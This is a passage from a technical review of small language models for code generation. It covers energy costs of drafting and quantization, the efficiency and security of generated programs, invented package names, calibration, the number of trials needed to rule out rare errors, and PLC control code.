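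$$\text{tokens per second} = \frac{K\alpha + 1}{K/v + T} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{board energy per token} = \frac{P\,K/v}{K\alpha + 1}.$$

These are the results for a Raspberry Pi 5 with Llama 3.1 70B (2024) in the cloud:

| Drafting model (2024) | Tokens drafted per round | Final tokens per second | Board energy per final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 | 4.50 | 0.84 J |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 3.76 | 0.48 J |
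| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 1.55 | 3.75 J |

Drafting only two tokens saves energy because the board does less work on tokens that the cloud rejects. The 8B model's drafts are more often right, but not by enough to make up for the extra time and energy that drafting takes.

The energy figures leave out the power the board draws while it waits for the drafted tokens to be checked. Li and colleagues assume that each check takes half a second. Liao and colleagues measured roughly 4 W for an idle Pi, so each wait uses about 2 J. A round with two drafted tokens yields about 2.4 final tokens, so waiting adds about 0.8 J per token to the 0.48 J figure.

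Sharing is also slower than letting the 1B model write alone at about 14 tokens per second, but it gives the user text of the 70B model's quality. The calculation also omits the cloud's energy use. Checking several tokens in one pass should reduce that energy use, but might reduce it only a little in a data center that already batches many users' requests.

### Quantized models for robot control

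Vision-language-action models control a robot directly, using camera images and an instruction to produce its movements. These models do not write code, but they run on the same kinds of boards, and researchers have tested whether quantization saves energy in closed-loop use, where the robot acts, observes the result and acts again.

*LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, November 2026) reported that quantization never lowered closed-loop energy on a Jetson AGX Thor, a robotics board with 128 GB of memory. Each configuration ran ten simulated tasks. With the 3.4B model π0.5 (2025), the GPU used 202 J per task at 16 bits and 220 to 246 J with standard 4-bit methods. With the 7B OpenVLA-OFT (2025), it used 249 J at 16 bits and 276 to 318 J at 4 bits. Quantization did reduce memory use, from 7.2 to about 3.4 GB for π0.5.

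On a server GPU, Bukhari and colleagues found that the quantized part of π0.5 processes hundreds of tokens in one pass, much as a language model reads a prompt. Arithmetic limits the speed of this part, so lower-precision numbers bring no benefit, and converting them back adds work. The part limited by memory speed stayed at 16 bits. When a language model generates code, its speed depends mainly on memory, so quantization is more likely to save energy there.

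The choice of software affected energy use more than quantization did. A compiled 16-bit version of π0.5 used 11.5 J per decision for the whole computer module, compared with 14.7 J in the researchers' own 16-bit software and about 17 J at 4 bits.

Quantized robot models can also run faster when they use software written for them. *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) reports that a 2-bit version of π0.5 took 74.6 ms per decision on a desktop GPU, compared with 81.6 ms at full precision. The 2-bit version succeeded in 58 of 75 trials with a real robot arm, and the full-precision version succeeded in 59. On the Jetson AGX Thor, the 2-bit version needed 44% less memory, but the paper gives no energy figures for that board.

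## Energy used by the programs that models write

A program that runs for years can use more energy than the model did in writing it, and a model that uses little energy can write inefficient programs. Measuring only the models is therefore not enough to determine which one saves energy overall.

### Three 3B models against two large ones

Ashraf, Danish and colleagues, in *Energy-Aware Code Generation with LLMs* (August 2025), compared Python programs from three 3B models and two large commercial ones. They took 150 problems from LeetCode, 50 each from the easy, medium and hard groups, and used the most upvoted human solution to each as a baseline. Each program ran ten times on a cloud server, where software estimated its energy from processor activity. The run times, memory and energies below are averages over the three difficulty groups:

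| Source of the code | Correct, of 150 | Run time | Peak memory | Energy per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 3B (2023) | 55 | 23.0 ms | 629.7 KB | 1.452 mWh |
| StableCode 3B (2024) | 97 | 22.7 ms | 629.8 KB | 1.451 mWh |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B (2024) | 106 | 24.0 ms | 630.6 KB | 1.456 mWh |
| GPT-4.0 (2023, size undisclosed) | 118 | 19.7 ms | 630.8 KB | 1.443 mWh |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner (2025) | 124 | 22.3 ms | 629.7 KB | 1.450 mWh |
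| Human solutions | – | 23.8 ms | 629.8 KB | 1.454 mWh |

GPT-4.0's programs were the fastest and used the least energy. However, energy use varied by less than 1%, while run times varied by about a fifth.

The energy readings probably consist mostly of overhead. A reading of 1.456 mWh is 5.2 J, and a program that used 5.2 J in 24 ms would draw over 200 W, far too much for a short Python script. Qwen2.5-Coder's programs ran 4.2 ms longer than GPT-4.0's and used 0.046 J more, which implies a plausible 11 W. At 11 W, a 24 ms run uses about 0.26 J. The other 95% of the reading would then be fixed overhead from starting Python and the measuring software, which would hide nearly any difference between two programs.

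### The 52% figure

The study's best-known result is that small models' code used the same or less energy on 79 of the 150 problems, or over 52%. A small model's program counted only if it was correct, which excluded incorrect programs that used less energy because they stopped early. The total includes problems that no small model solved.

The count of 79 problems is hard to interpret. Ashraf and colleagues list 33 such problems for Qwen2.5-Coder, 29 for StableCode and 17 for StarCoderBase, which add up to 79. Either they credited each problem to only one model, or they counted some problems more than once. If they counted some more than once, only 31% of the small models' 258 correct programs met the energy condition, and the number of different problems could be as low as 33. The paper also describes the condition once as matching both the large models and the human solutions, and once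 as matching either.

Ashraf and colleagues also did not measure the energy used to run any of the models. The 52% figure covers only the finished programs, so it can't support the claim that small models use less energy to write code.

### Why leaving out wrong programs can mislead

Excluding incorrect programs is necessary, because a program that crashes at once uses almost no energy. But it distorts averages when the models solve different problems. Suppose a test has 10 easy and 10 hard problems, and the small model's programs use 20% more energy on every one:

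| | Energy per easy program | Energy per hard program | Problems solved | Average over solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1.2 J | 12 J | 9 easy, 1 hard | 2.3 J |
| Large model | 1 J | 10 J | 10 easy, 10 hard | 5.5 J |

The small model looks more than twice as efficient only because it failed nearly all the problems whose solutions need a lot of energy. Comparing two models only on problems that both solve avoids this distortion. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 current models this way.

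The distortion can't have been large in the August 2025 averages, since the readings for hard problems were less than 1% above those for easy ones. It matters more where energy varies widely between problems.

### Asking for efficient code

A follow-up, *Toward Green Code* (Ashraf, Danish and colleagues, 2025), asked four models of 3B to 7B parameters to make human-written solutions more efficient. It tested four ways of prompting on 150 problems, which produced 2,400 programs. Programs from the best combination, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B with chain-of-thought prompting, used an average of 1.7112 mWh per run, 0.06% less than the human code's 1.7122 mWh. Programs from CodeLlama 7B (2023) and Phi-3 3.8B (2024) never averaged less than the human code, whichever way the models were prompted.

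A difference of 0.06% is too small to show that prompting helped. The human solutions took about 6 ms in this study, a quarter of the time in the first study, yet their energy readings were 18% higher, which again points to a large fixed overhead. The paper doesn't report correctness scores either, so a model could have reduced energy use by breaking the program. In the chain-of-thought condition, the much larger GPT-5 wrote the optimization strategy that the small model followed.

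Di Bernardo, Capozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Dream of Energy-Efficient Code?*, used a better method. They repeated each program in a loop for at least two seconds, which makes start-up overhead less important, and compared it with a human solution to the same problem. Their 812 Python problems came from EffiBench, a collection of LeetCode problems chosen to test efficiency. They discarded incorrect programs. "Wins" in the table are programs that used at least 10% less energy than the human solution, and "losses" are programs that used at least 10% more:

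| Model | Correct | Average energy, human = 1 | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 78.5% | 1.68 | 262 | 255 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 54.8% | 1.48 | 185 | 165 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | 46.8% | 2.23 | 133 | 165 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 20.8% | 3.29 | 63 | 74 |
| WizardCoder 7B (2023) | 12.2% | 6.20 | 34 | 56 |
| Gemma 7B (2024) | 10.1% | 7.07 | 28 | 46 |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 9.9% | 9.45 | 14 | 52 |
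| CodeLlama 7B (2023) | 5.9% | 5.83 | 17 | 27 |

Di Bernardo and colleagues conclude that generated code is less efficient than human code on average. But GPT-4o's programs used less energy than the human programs slightly more often than they used more, so a minority of very wasteful programs must account for its average energy ratio of 1.68. Averaging ratios also exaggerates the gap. A program that uses twice as much energy as the human version scores 2 and one that uses half as much scores 0.5, so the average is 1.25 even though the two differences are proportionally equal.

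The 7B and 8B models did worse on both measures, even though they presumably solved mostly the easier problems. This is the clearest evidence here that small models write less efficient programs. But these models date from 2023 and 2024 and solved at most a fifth of the problems, and CodeLlama's average comes from only 48 programs.

The wasted energy came mainly from poor choices of algorithm and data structure. For example, one problem asks how to split a whole number into parts whose product is as large as possible. Gemini's program tried every split of every smaller number, so the number of steps grew with the square of the input. GPT-3.5's program repeatedly subtracted three, which gives the same answer in far fewer steps.

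When the prompt asked for energy-efficient code, the programs used more energy on average. On problems that a model solved with both prompts, GPT-4o's new programs used an average of 1.17 times the energy of its old ones, and the other models' averages ranged from 1.32 to 2.18 times. Showing the model its own program with a profiler report, which lists where the program spent its time, worked better for GPT-4o. Its average energy use fell from 1.68 to 1.32 times that of human-written programs, but its share of correct programs also fell, from 78.5% to 71.9%. Llama 3 8B's average fell from 3.29 to 1.46 times, while its share of correct programs fell from 20.8% to 7.5%. Llama may have broken its inefficient programs more often than it made them efficient.

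*Improving the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs through Effective Prompting* (2026) reports that 8 of 21 prompting techniques consistently improved the energy efficiency of Python code in tests with three models.

### How little evidence covers small models

Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026) searched five databases in October 2025 for their systematic review, *Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models*, and found 4,327 publications. Only 18 studies met their criteria, one of which was that the study tested the generated code's energy use. Two of the 18 examined only small models, which the review defines as those with 7B parameters or fewer, and four examined both small and larger models. Two of these six are the studies by Ashraf and colleagues, one of whom, Danish, also co-wrote the review.

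Only 13 of the 18 studies fully checked that programs worked before comparing their energy. Nine studies compared generated code with human code. Eight found no advantage for the generated code, and the ninth, the August 2025 comparison, had mixed results. No study fine-tuned a model to write more efficient code, and none was about software for embedded systems, although two ran general programs on a Raspberry Pi.

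### When a larger model repays its energy

Suppose a large model L needs more energy than a small model S to produce a working program, but its program uses less energy per run. If G is the energy for producing the program, failed attempts included, and e is the energy per run, the large model breaks even after

$$N = \frac{G_L - G_S}{e_S - e_L}$$

runs. If the large model's program is no more efficient, it never breaks even.

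*Green Code or Costly Code?* (Emami, Weigell and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic values for G. In the study, 11 open models wrote solutions to EffiBench's 1,000 problems and then revised them in five rounds, with profiler measurements after each round. The last column assumes a hypothetical case in which the larger model's program uses 0.05 J less per run than the 4B model's. This equals the largest saving that Qwen3.5-27B achieved over human code.

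| Model (2026) | Energy for 1,000 problems | Solved | Energy per solved problem | Runs to break even with 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.87 MJ | 51.3% | 1.7 kJ | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.60 MJ | 66.8% | 2.4 kJ | 14,000 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2.31 MJ | 78.6% | 2.9 kJ | 25,000 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.43 MJ | 81.0% | 7.9 kJ | 125,000 |

A script that runs once a day takes about 340 years to reach 125,000 runs, while a service that handles one request per second takes 35 hours. A control routine would save much less energy per run but runs far more often. If the better version saves a tenth of a millijoule per cycle at 100 cycles per second, the savings equal the 27B model's extra 6.2 kJ after 62 million cycles, or about a week.

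Emami and colleagues calculated break-even points against human code instead of a smaller model's code, and counted no energy for the human's work. In 38 of 44 combinations of model and settings, the generated programs used more energy per run than the human ones, so no number of runs would make up for the energy used to generate them. In the other six, the median break-even point was about 210,000 runs.

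Even those six are doubtful. In three of them, the model solved fewer than 13% of the problems, so its programs may have looked efficient because those problems were less demanding. Some of the losses are also hard to believe. With one setting, Ministral 3B's programs ran 5% faster than the human solutions but supposedly used more than seven times the energy. The time and energy averages may cover different sets of programs.

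Optimizing a program recovers the energy used to optimize it much sooner when the original program is very inefficient. Emami and colleagues cite earlier work by Coignion, Quinton and Rouvoy in which optimization cut one program's energy use from 318 J to 2.6 J per run and broke even within 100 runs. In another case from the same work, optimization saved 49% per run but took 220,324 runs to break even.

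### From Python puzzles to control code

The Python evidence about wasteful algorithms should carry over to compiled code, because a wasteful algorithm is wasteful in any language. Rua and colleagues tested seven languages, including C++, and found that LeetCode problems whose run times varied widely in Python tended to show wide variation in the other languages too. Energy use also closely followed run time, but the fastest program for a problem used the least energy in only 64% of cases, partly because a faster program can draw more power.

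Rankings of models carry over less well from one language to another. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked second for the speed of its C++ programs but tenth for Python. Rua and colleagues give no parameter counts, so we can't tell from their results whether small models do relatively better or worse in compiled languages. The review by Masthan Ali and colleagues includes only one study in which a small model, CodeLlama 7B, wrote C++. Its C++ and Python used substantially more energy than human code on tasks limited by the processor, but its JavaScript used less than the human version on all three tasks.

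Energy figures in joules don't carry over from one programming language to another. On one benchmark program, Rua and colleagues found that the typical Python version took about 51 times as long as the typical C++ version. An energy saving measured in Python may almost disappear after compilation, and so may the benefit of a larger model. Choosing a compiled language can matter far more than choosing between models, since the average run times of the programs they wrote for the LeetCode problems differed by a factor of at most 1.6.

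Control programs also differ from puzzles because many only read a few sensors, do a short calculation and set a few outputs, which leaves little room for a better algorithm. They then wait for the next cycle. If the processor draws the same power while it waits, a routine that finishes in half the time saves no energy. A faster routine saves energy only if the processor can sleep or slow down between cycles, or if the lighter program lets the designer choose a smaller processor.

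## Studies of invented, insecure and inconsistent code

Two models with the same pass rate can fail in different ways. One may write programs that crash at once, while the other writes programs that run well until an attacker sends unusual input. If a small model's extra failures are visible, tests can catch them and retrying takes little compute. The model is harder to use safely if it makes more of the errors that tests miss, or if nothing indicates when it is likely to be wrong.

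### Invented packages

Python and JavaScript programs usually rely on packages, which programmers install by name from a public registry. Language models sometimes generate the names of packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under one of these names and wait for someone to install it. This is called slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. They took package names from install commands and also asked each model which packages its code or the task needed. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% were missing from the registries. The average was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for open models. That gap mixes several causes, because almost all the open models had 34B parameters or fewer and all of them ran quantized. Comparisons within a family are more informative:

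| Model (2023) | Invented names, Python | Invented names, JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 13.6% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 16.6% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 16.5% | 17.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.1% | 35.7% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 18.0% | 28.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 21.1% | 34.6% |

The rate falls steadily with model size only for DeepSeek-Coder in JavaScript. In Python, the smallest DeepSeek model had the lowest rate. CodeLlama 13B had a lower rate than CodeLlama 34B in both languages.

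A follow-up, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer effect among very small models. The researchers asked models to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. They counted standard-library modules as real, although registries do not list them. In Python, this correction alone lowered the average hallucination rate from 32.3% to 24.7%.

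| Family | Sizes | Share of all names invented | Average share per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 1B → 4B | 38.2% → 18.4% | 24.2% → 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | 1.5B → 3B | 47.9% → 27.6% | 30.0% → 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (2023) | 1.3B → 6.7B | 39.2% → 20.9% | 21.9% → 20.2% |

The larger model's rate of invented package names is 18 to 20 points lower when counted over all names, but only 2 to 6 points lower when averaged over prompts. The smaller models answer some prompts with long lists of mostly invented names, which weigh heavily in the count over all names. Qwen2.5 1.5B named more than three times as many packages as the 3B model. However, the average over prompts makes DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B look better than it is, because an answer that names no packages counts as zero.

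Random sampling explains much of the Qwen gap. When the models always chose the most probable token, the average over the four languages fell from 47% to 23% for the 1.5B model and from 26% to 19% for the 3B model. But the same change made DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B worse, raising its average from 39% to 52%.

Adding a few real packages to the prompt can also affect the rate of invented packages more than model size does. With such a list, Gemma 3 1B invented 2.9% of its Rust packages instead of 39.9%, and the 4B model invented 8.6%. In JavaScript, the list raised the 1B model's rate from 33.7% to 60.9%, probably because the search that supplied it returned unsuitable packages.

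Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the original Python and JavaScript prompts on five recent models in April 2026. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they gave. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, an open model with 671B parameters, was 4.8%, so openness alone probably does not explain the 2024 gap between open and closed models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a slightly lower rate (3.6%) than Anthropic's larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 (4.1%). Churilov tested no small open models, and he took names from import statements and install commands instead of asking the models for lists, so comparisons with the 2024 rates are rough.

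Checking that a package exists does not show that it is safe. Churilov found 2,282 invented package names, and within about six months 25 of them had been registered, at least one with malware.

### Invented functions and impossible requests

A model can also name a real package but call a function that the package does not have. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Delulu*, took files from public repositories and removed a short piece from each. For every gap, they had the correct code and a version with one invented method, parameter, variable or import. The models saw only the surrounding code. These are the results for six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder (2024):

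| Parameters | Completions that ran correctly | Completions closer to the invented version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 43.6% | 2.0% |
| 1.5B | 64.7% | 1.6% |
| 3B | 76.7% | 1.7% |
| 7B | 71.1% | 1.1% |
| 14B | 81.5% | 1.0% |
| 32B | 84.5% | 1.0% |

The overall failure rate fell from 56% for the smallest model to 16% for the largest, while the share of completions that resembled the invented version only halved. The last column leaves out any invention that differs from the prepared one, so the true rates of invention are probably higher. Many of the other failures had more ordinary causes. For example, the 7B model did worse than the 3B model partly because it kept writing past the end of the gap.

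Imports were the hardest category at every size. The 32B model got 77% of them right, against 85% to 91% in the other three categories. The variables in scope can be found in the file, but information about which modules a package contains has to come from the model's training.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) found a similar split when it tested models on requests they should have refused, either because no program could do the task or because the request named something that does not exist. On tasks that were impossible in theory, the failure rate fell from 84% for models of up to 7B parameters to 49% for those of 14B to 32B and 32% for those of 80B or more. When requests named made-up JavaScript or Rust packages, models of up to 7B failed every time, and larger models did only slightly better. Size therefore seems to help most when a model can work out from the request itself that something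 is wrong. The size groups mix model families, so some of the difference may come from training rather than size.

### Code that works but is insecure

A program can pass all its functional tests and still let an attacker read private files. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested whether code written by 32 models was both functional and secure. The models wrote 100 programs for each of 119 short tasks in five languages. Each task involves a security risk that the prompt does not mention. One test checks whether the program works, and another runs it on an attacker's input.

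The study mainly measures the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that both work and withstand the attack. For the newest large models, this gap ranged from 13 percentage points (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), so passing the functional tests was poor evidence of security. With 50 attempts, the gap is the share of tasks for which a model produces at least one working program but none that also withstands the attack.

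Four of the comparisons set a model below 40B against a much larger one from the same family. A positive number means that the small model had the wider gap:

| Small model | Large model | One attempt | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B-A3B (2025) | Qwen3 235B-A22B (2025) | +1.0 points | +9.8 points |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B (2025) | Qwen3-Coder 480B-A35B (2025) | −2.9 points | −1.0 points |
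| GLM-4.7-Flash 30B-A3B (2026) | GLM-4.7 355B (2025) | +1.9 points | −1.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (2026) | −0.4 points | −0.5 points |

Only the 9.8-point difference is statistically significant. For the two Qwen3.5 models, the published p-value implies that the true difference on one attempt is probably no more than about three points in either direction. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that the compact model was worse in eight of nine significant comparisons, but seven of those eight involve commercial models of undisclosed size or DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284B parameters. They tested no open model below 27B, so the results don't cover models that fit on an embedded board.

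GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.7 wrote similar numbers of programs that worked but were insecure. GLM-4.7-Flash wrote fewer working programs overall, so a larger share of its working programs were insecure. For example, if 20% of a model's programs work but are insecure, that is 22% of its working programs when 90% work and 33% when 60% work. This share matters to anyone who uses tests to discard broken programs.

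Training can change a model's security even when its size stays the same. DeepSeek V3 (2024) and V3.2 (2025) both have 671B parameters, but with 50 attempts the newer model's gap was 11 points narrower. Training can also make security worse. Qwen3-Coder 480B-A35B is newer and larger than Qwen3 235B-A22B, but its gap was 7 points wider.

Some weaknesses affected nearly every model. Both small and large models produced code that wrote outside text into log files without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. C, a common choice for embedded software, was the language with the highest share of insecure programs for 27 of the 32 models. In tasks that required checking a digital signature, 71% of the working C programs were insecure, compared with 4% in Python, where the library forces the programmer to name the signing algorithm.

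Studies that compare unrelated models are harder to interpret. In *Broken by Default* (2026), 62.4% of programs from GPT-4o (2024) were vulnerable, compared with 48.4% from Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), which is cheaper but also a year newer. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) found the targeted vulnerability in 15.0% of GPT-4o's programs and 4.0% of those from StarCoder2 15B (2024). These rates cover all programs, whether or not they worked, and code that does little may give an attacker less to exploit. StarCoder2 15B filled only 37% of the gaps correctly in the tests by Erfanian and colleagues.

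### Different answers to the same request

If a model solves a task with probability p, two independent attempts have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% for p = 0.5 and 18% for p = 0.9. A less accurate model can therefore look less consistent even if it has no separate problem with consistency.

Many errors recur when a model is given the same prompt again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same invented name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. Results clustered at these two extremes for all four models tested, including CodeLlama 7B and GPT-4 Turbo. Repeating a prompt can therefore expose a random error, but several answers can agree and still be wrong.

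Always choosing the most probable token removes nearly all variation between runs, as *Code Roulette* (2025) confirmed for four models, but the code can still change when the prompt does. In the same experiments, a few typing errors changed the code considerably, although the study measured how similar the programs were, not whether they still worked. An earlier study of GitHub's Copilot, cited in *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025), found that rewording a request changed the suggested code in 46% of cases.

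Small models also depend more on detailed instructions. *More Than a Score* (2025) varied the amount of prompt detail for several sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Larger models needed less detail to reach the same score. The gap between sizes was modest on HumanEval and much wider on ParEval, a set of more specialized tasks. The most detailed prompts raised the 14B model's score on one part of ParEval from 66.7% to 96.7%. A careful specification can thus make up for a lack of size, but it takes work to write, and a very detailed prompt may already contain much of the solution.

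Evidence on how model size affects sensitivity to rewording alone comes mostly from outside programming. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) found that smaller models were more sensitive on general language tasks, where changing the vocabulary improved Gemma 7B's results by up to 10.2%. Llama 3 models were less sensitive than the others, so model family matters too.

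### Whether confidence identifies the failures

A user who wants to pass only the hard cases to a larger model needs a sign that the small model's answer is wrong. One option is to ask the model how sure it is. Another is to compute a confidence from the probabilities of the tokens it chose. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) calls a model perfectly calibrated if predictions made with a confidence of, say, 70% are correct 70% of the time. The usual measure sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the mismatch:

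$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr| ,$$

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n the total. If a model gives 100 programs a confidence of 90% and 60 of them work, the error is 0.30.

Confidence is useful for sorting programs only if wrong ones receive lower confidence than right ones, which a low calibration error does not guarantee. A model that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence does not show which 40 programs in every hundred to pass on.

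A model's stated confidence seems to depend little on its size or skill. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model and task. Larger models were better calibrated only because their accuracy rose toward that level. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 22.4% of a set of misleading questions correctly, which is worse than guessing. The study tested question answering, not code, but if the pattern carries over, a small model that claims to be 90% sure is much less likely to be right than a large model that claims the same.

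Computed confidence has been no more reliable in large models than in small ones, at least for revising code. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports these calibration errors for one of its methods under two measures of correctness:

| Model | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 0.08 | 0.09 |
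| CodeLlama 7B (2023) | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CodeLlama 70B (2024) | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The larger model is better calibrated on the first measure and worse on the second.

Handing a task to a larger model also helps only if that model does not make the same mistake. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) took 85 prompts on which Llama 3.1 8B had repeatedly failed a package check and gave them to Llama 3.3 70B (2024). Only 14 then passed, and Raj and Sahu recommend a fallback model from another family. The evidence for shared errors is weak because their detector flagged many names that are correct in import statements. "pil" accounted for 36 of the 179 flags, although PIL is the normal import name of the image package Pillow, and a larger model that writes the same correct line also fails. About a third of the prompts were also designed to provoke errors.

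### Side effects of quantization

A quantized model can keep nearly the same overall score and still get worse at something the benchmark hardly covers. If 2% of the tasks are in a rare programming language and the pass rate in that language drops from 60% to 30%, the overall score falls by only 0.6 points.

*Smaller = Weaker?* tested the robustness of code models, meaning how well they cope with disturbances, by attacking them with altered prompts and adding noise to their parameters. Quantized models could withstand these disturbances better than the originals.

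Little research has measured how quantization affects the security of generated code. Spracklen and colleagues ran all their open models in quantized form, and Santos de Moura and colleagues used the vendors' quantized versions where available. Neither study ran the same models at full precision, so their results cannot show whether quantization adds invented packages or vulnerabilities. The studies also did not test pruning, which removes parameters.

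### How many trials a rare error requires

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how often rare, severe errors occur. If 95% of programs pass their tests, up to 5% could contain a severe error, but the true share might be 4% or one in a million. It could also exceed 5% if the tests cannot detect the error, as with the insecure programs that passed every functional test.

Direct evidence requires many trials. If severe errors occur with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, so

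$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p} .$$

| Severe error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

A model that solved all 164 HumanEval problems at the first attempt could still fail on up to 1.8% of similar problems. Showing that a model makes severe errors in no more than 1 in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 trials if no severe error occurs, and about 4,700 if one does.

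The trials must use different tasks that resemble the real work, because repeating one prompt mostly repeats the same errors. They also need a check that can detect severe errors. A new model version requires new trials, since an update can bring back old faults. Santos de Moura and colleagues found GPT-5.6 Luna less secure than the older GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses they examined closely. At 37 seconds per function, a Raspberry Pi 5 would take 31 hours to generate the programs needed for the 1-in-1,000 limit and about three and a half years for the one-in-a-million limit.

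## Trials and safety rules in industrial control

A PLC repeats its program for as long as the machine runs. If it starts a repetition, or scan, every 10 milliseconds, it runs 8.64 million scans a day. A fault that appears in one scan in a million would then appear about nine times a day, and may move a valve or a motor each time.

### What control code demands

The controller has to finish each scan before the next one is due. A loop that takes too long on unusual data can miss that deadline even if its result is correct. Variables also keep their values between scans, so the order of two lines of code can change what the machine does.

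The following example is in Structured Text, a Pascal-like language defined in the international standard IEC 61131-3. A motion sensor should switch on a light, and a timer should keep it on for five seconds after the motion ends:

```
lampTimer(PT := T#5s);
lampTimer.IN := motion;
light := lampTimer.Q;
```

The first line runs the timer, the second gives it the current sensor value, and the third copies its output to the light. The code compiles, but the timer always uses the sensor value from the previous scan, so the light comes on one scan late. The correct version passes the value in the call: `lampTimer(IN := motion, PT := T#5s);`.

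*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports this fault in a program written by a model. It also describes shift register code by GPT-4o (2024) that copied four bits in the wrong order, so shifting a 0 into 1111 gave 0000 instead of 0111.

Other faults come from the equipment. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper closes slowly but within its permitted range, the lift rises without the workpiece. The commands are in the right order, but the program does not check that the gripper is holding anything.

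Manufacturers also have their own dialects and function blocks, which are ready-made components for tasks such as timing and counting. *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf, 2025) reports that a timer written for Siemens software will not compile on a Mitsubishi Electric iQ-R controller. Mitsubishi's software also uses a separate label table for variable declarations, whereas most Structured Text code includes them in the program itself.

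Models have seen little industrial control code in training because firms rarely publish working control programs. Many PLC programs are diagrams, which are even harder for them to generate. *Generation of PLC Code using Large Language Models* (2026) compared the large models Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Grok V3, and found function block diagrams more error-prone than Structured Text, partly because the diagrams' file format needs many cross-references.

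### Why firms want local models

Control programs can reveal how a factory makes its products, and some operators of critical infrastructure prohibit cloud-dependent tools. In an interview study that Kersting and colleagues cite, industrial firms rated the importance of data protection at 8.9 out of 10 and quality at 8.7. Yet the best-known commercial assistants come from partnerships with Microsoft, a cloud company. *Recent Advances in PLC Programming Using Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (Mező and Jacsó, 2026) lists products that Siemens, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric developed with Microsoft.

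However, a local model need not be small. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA run DeepSeek V4 Flash (284B) and the still larger V4 Pro on their own servers. It gives an average saving of 45% in PLC development time, based on internal project reports. A company that needs confidentiality therefore has a reason to run models on its own hardware, but this is a reason to choose a small model only if that hardware is a laptop or a plant PC.

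### Trials that stop at the compiler

The assistant that Kersting and colleagues built with Mitsubishi Electric retrieves passages from manuals and function block descriptions, adds them to the prompt, and sends the resulting code to Mitsubishi's compiler. If the code fails to compile, the assistant returns the error messages to the model, which generates a new version. The local model was DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a 16B mixture-of-experts model from 2024, quantized to about 10 GB. The team fine-tuned it on exercises that GPT-4.1 wrote, using only those that compiled.

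Each set-up then wrote 100 programs. The last column subtracts the repaired programs from the total:

| Model | Retrieval | Compiled | Compiled at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | yes | 87% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | no | 56% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | yes | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | no | 38% | 33% |
| Local 16B, fine-tuned | yes | 86% | 59% |
| Local 16B, fine-tuned | no | 73% | 51% |
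| Local, not fine-tuned | yes | 25% | 13% |
| Local, not fine-tuned | no | 23% | 6% |

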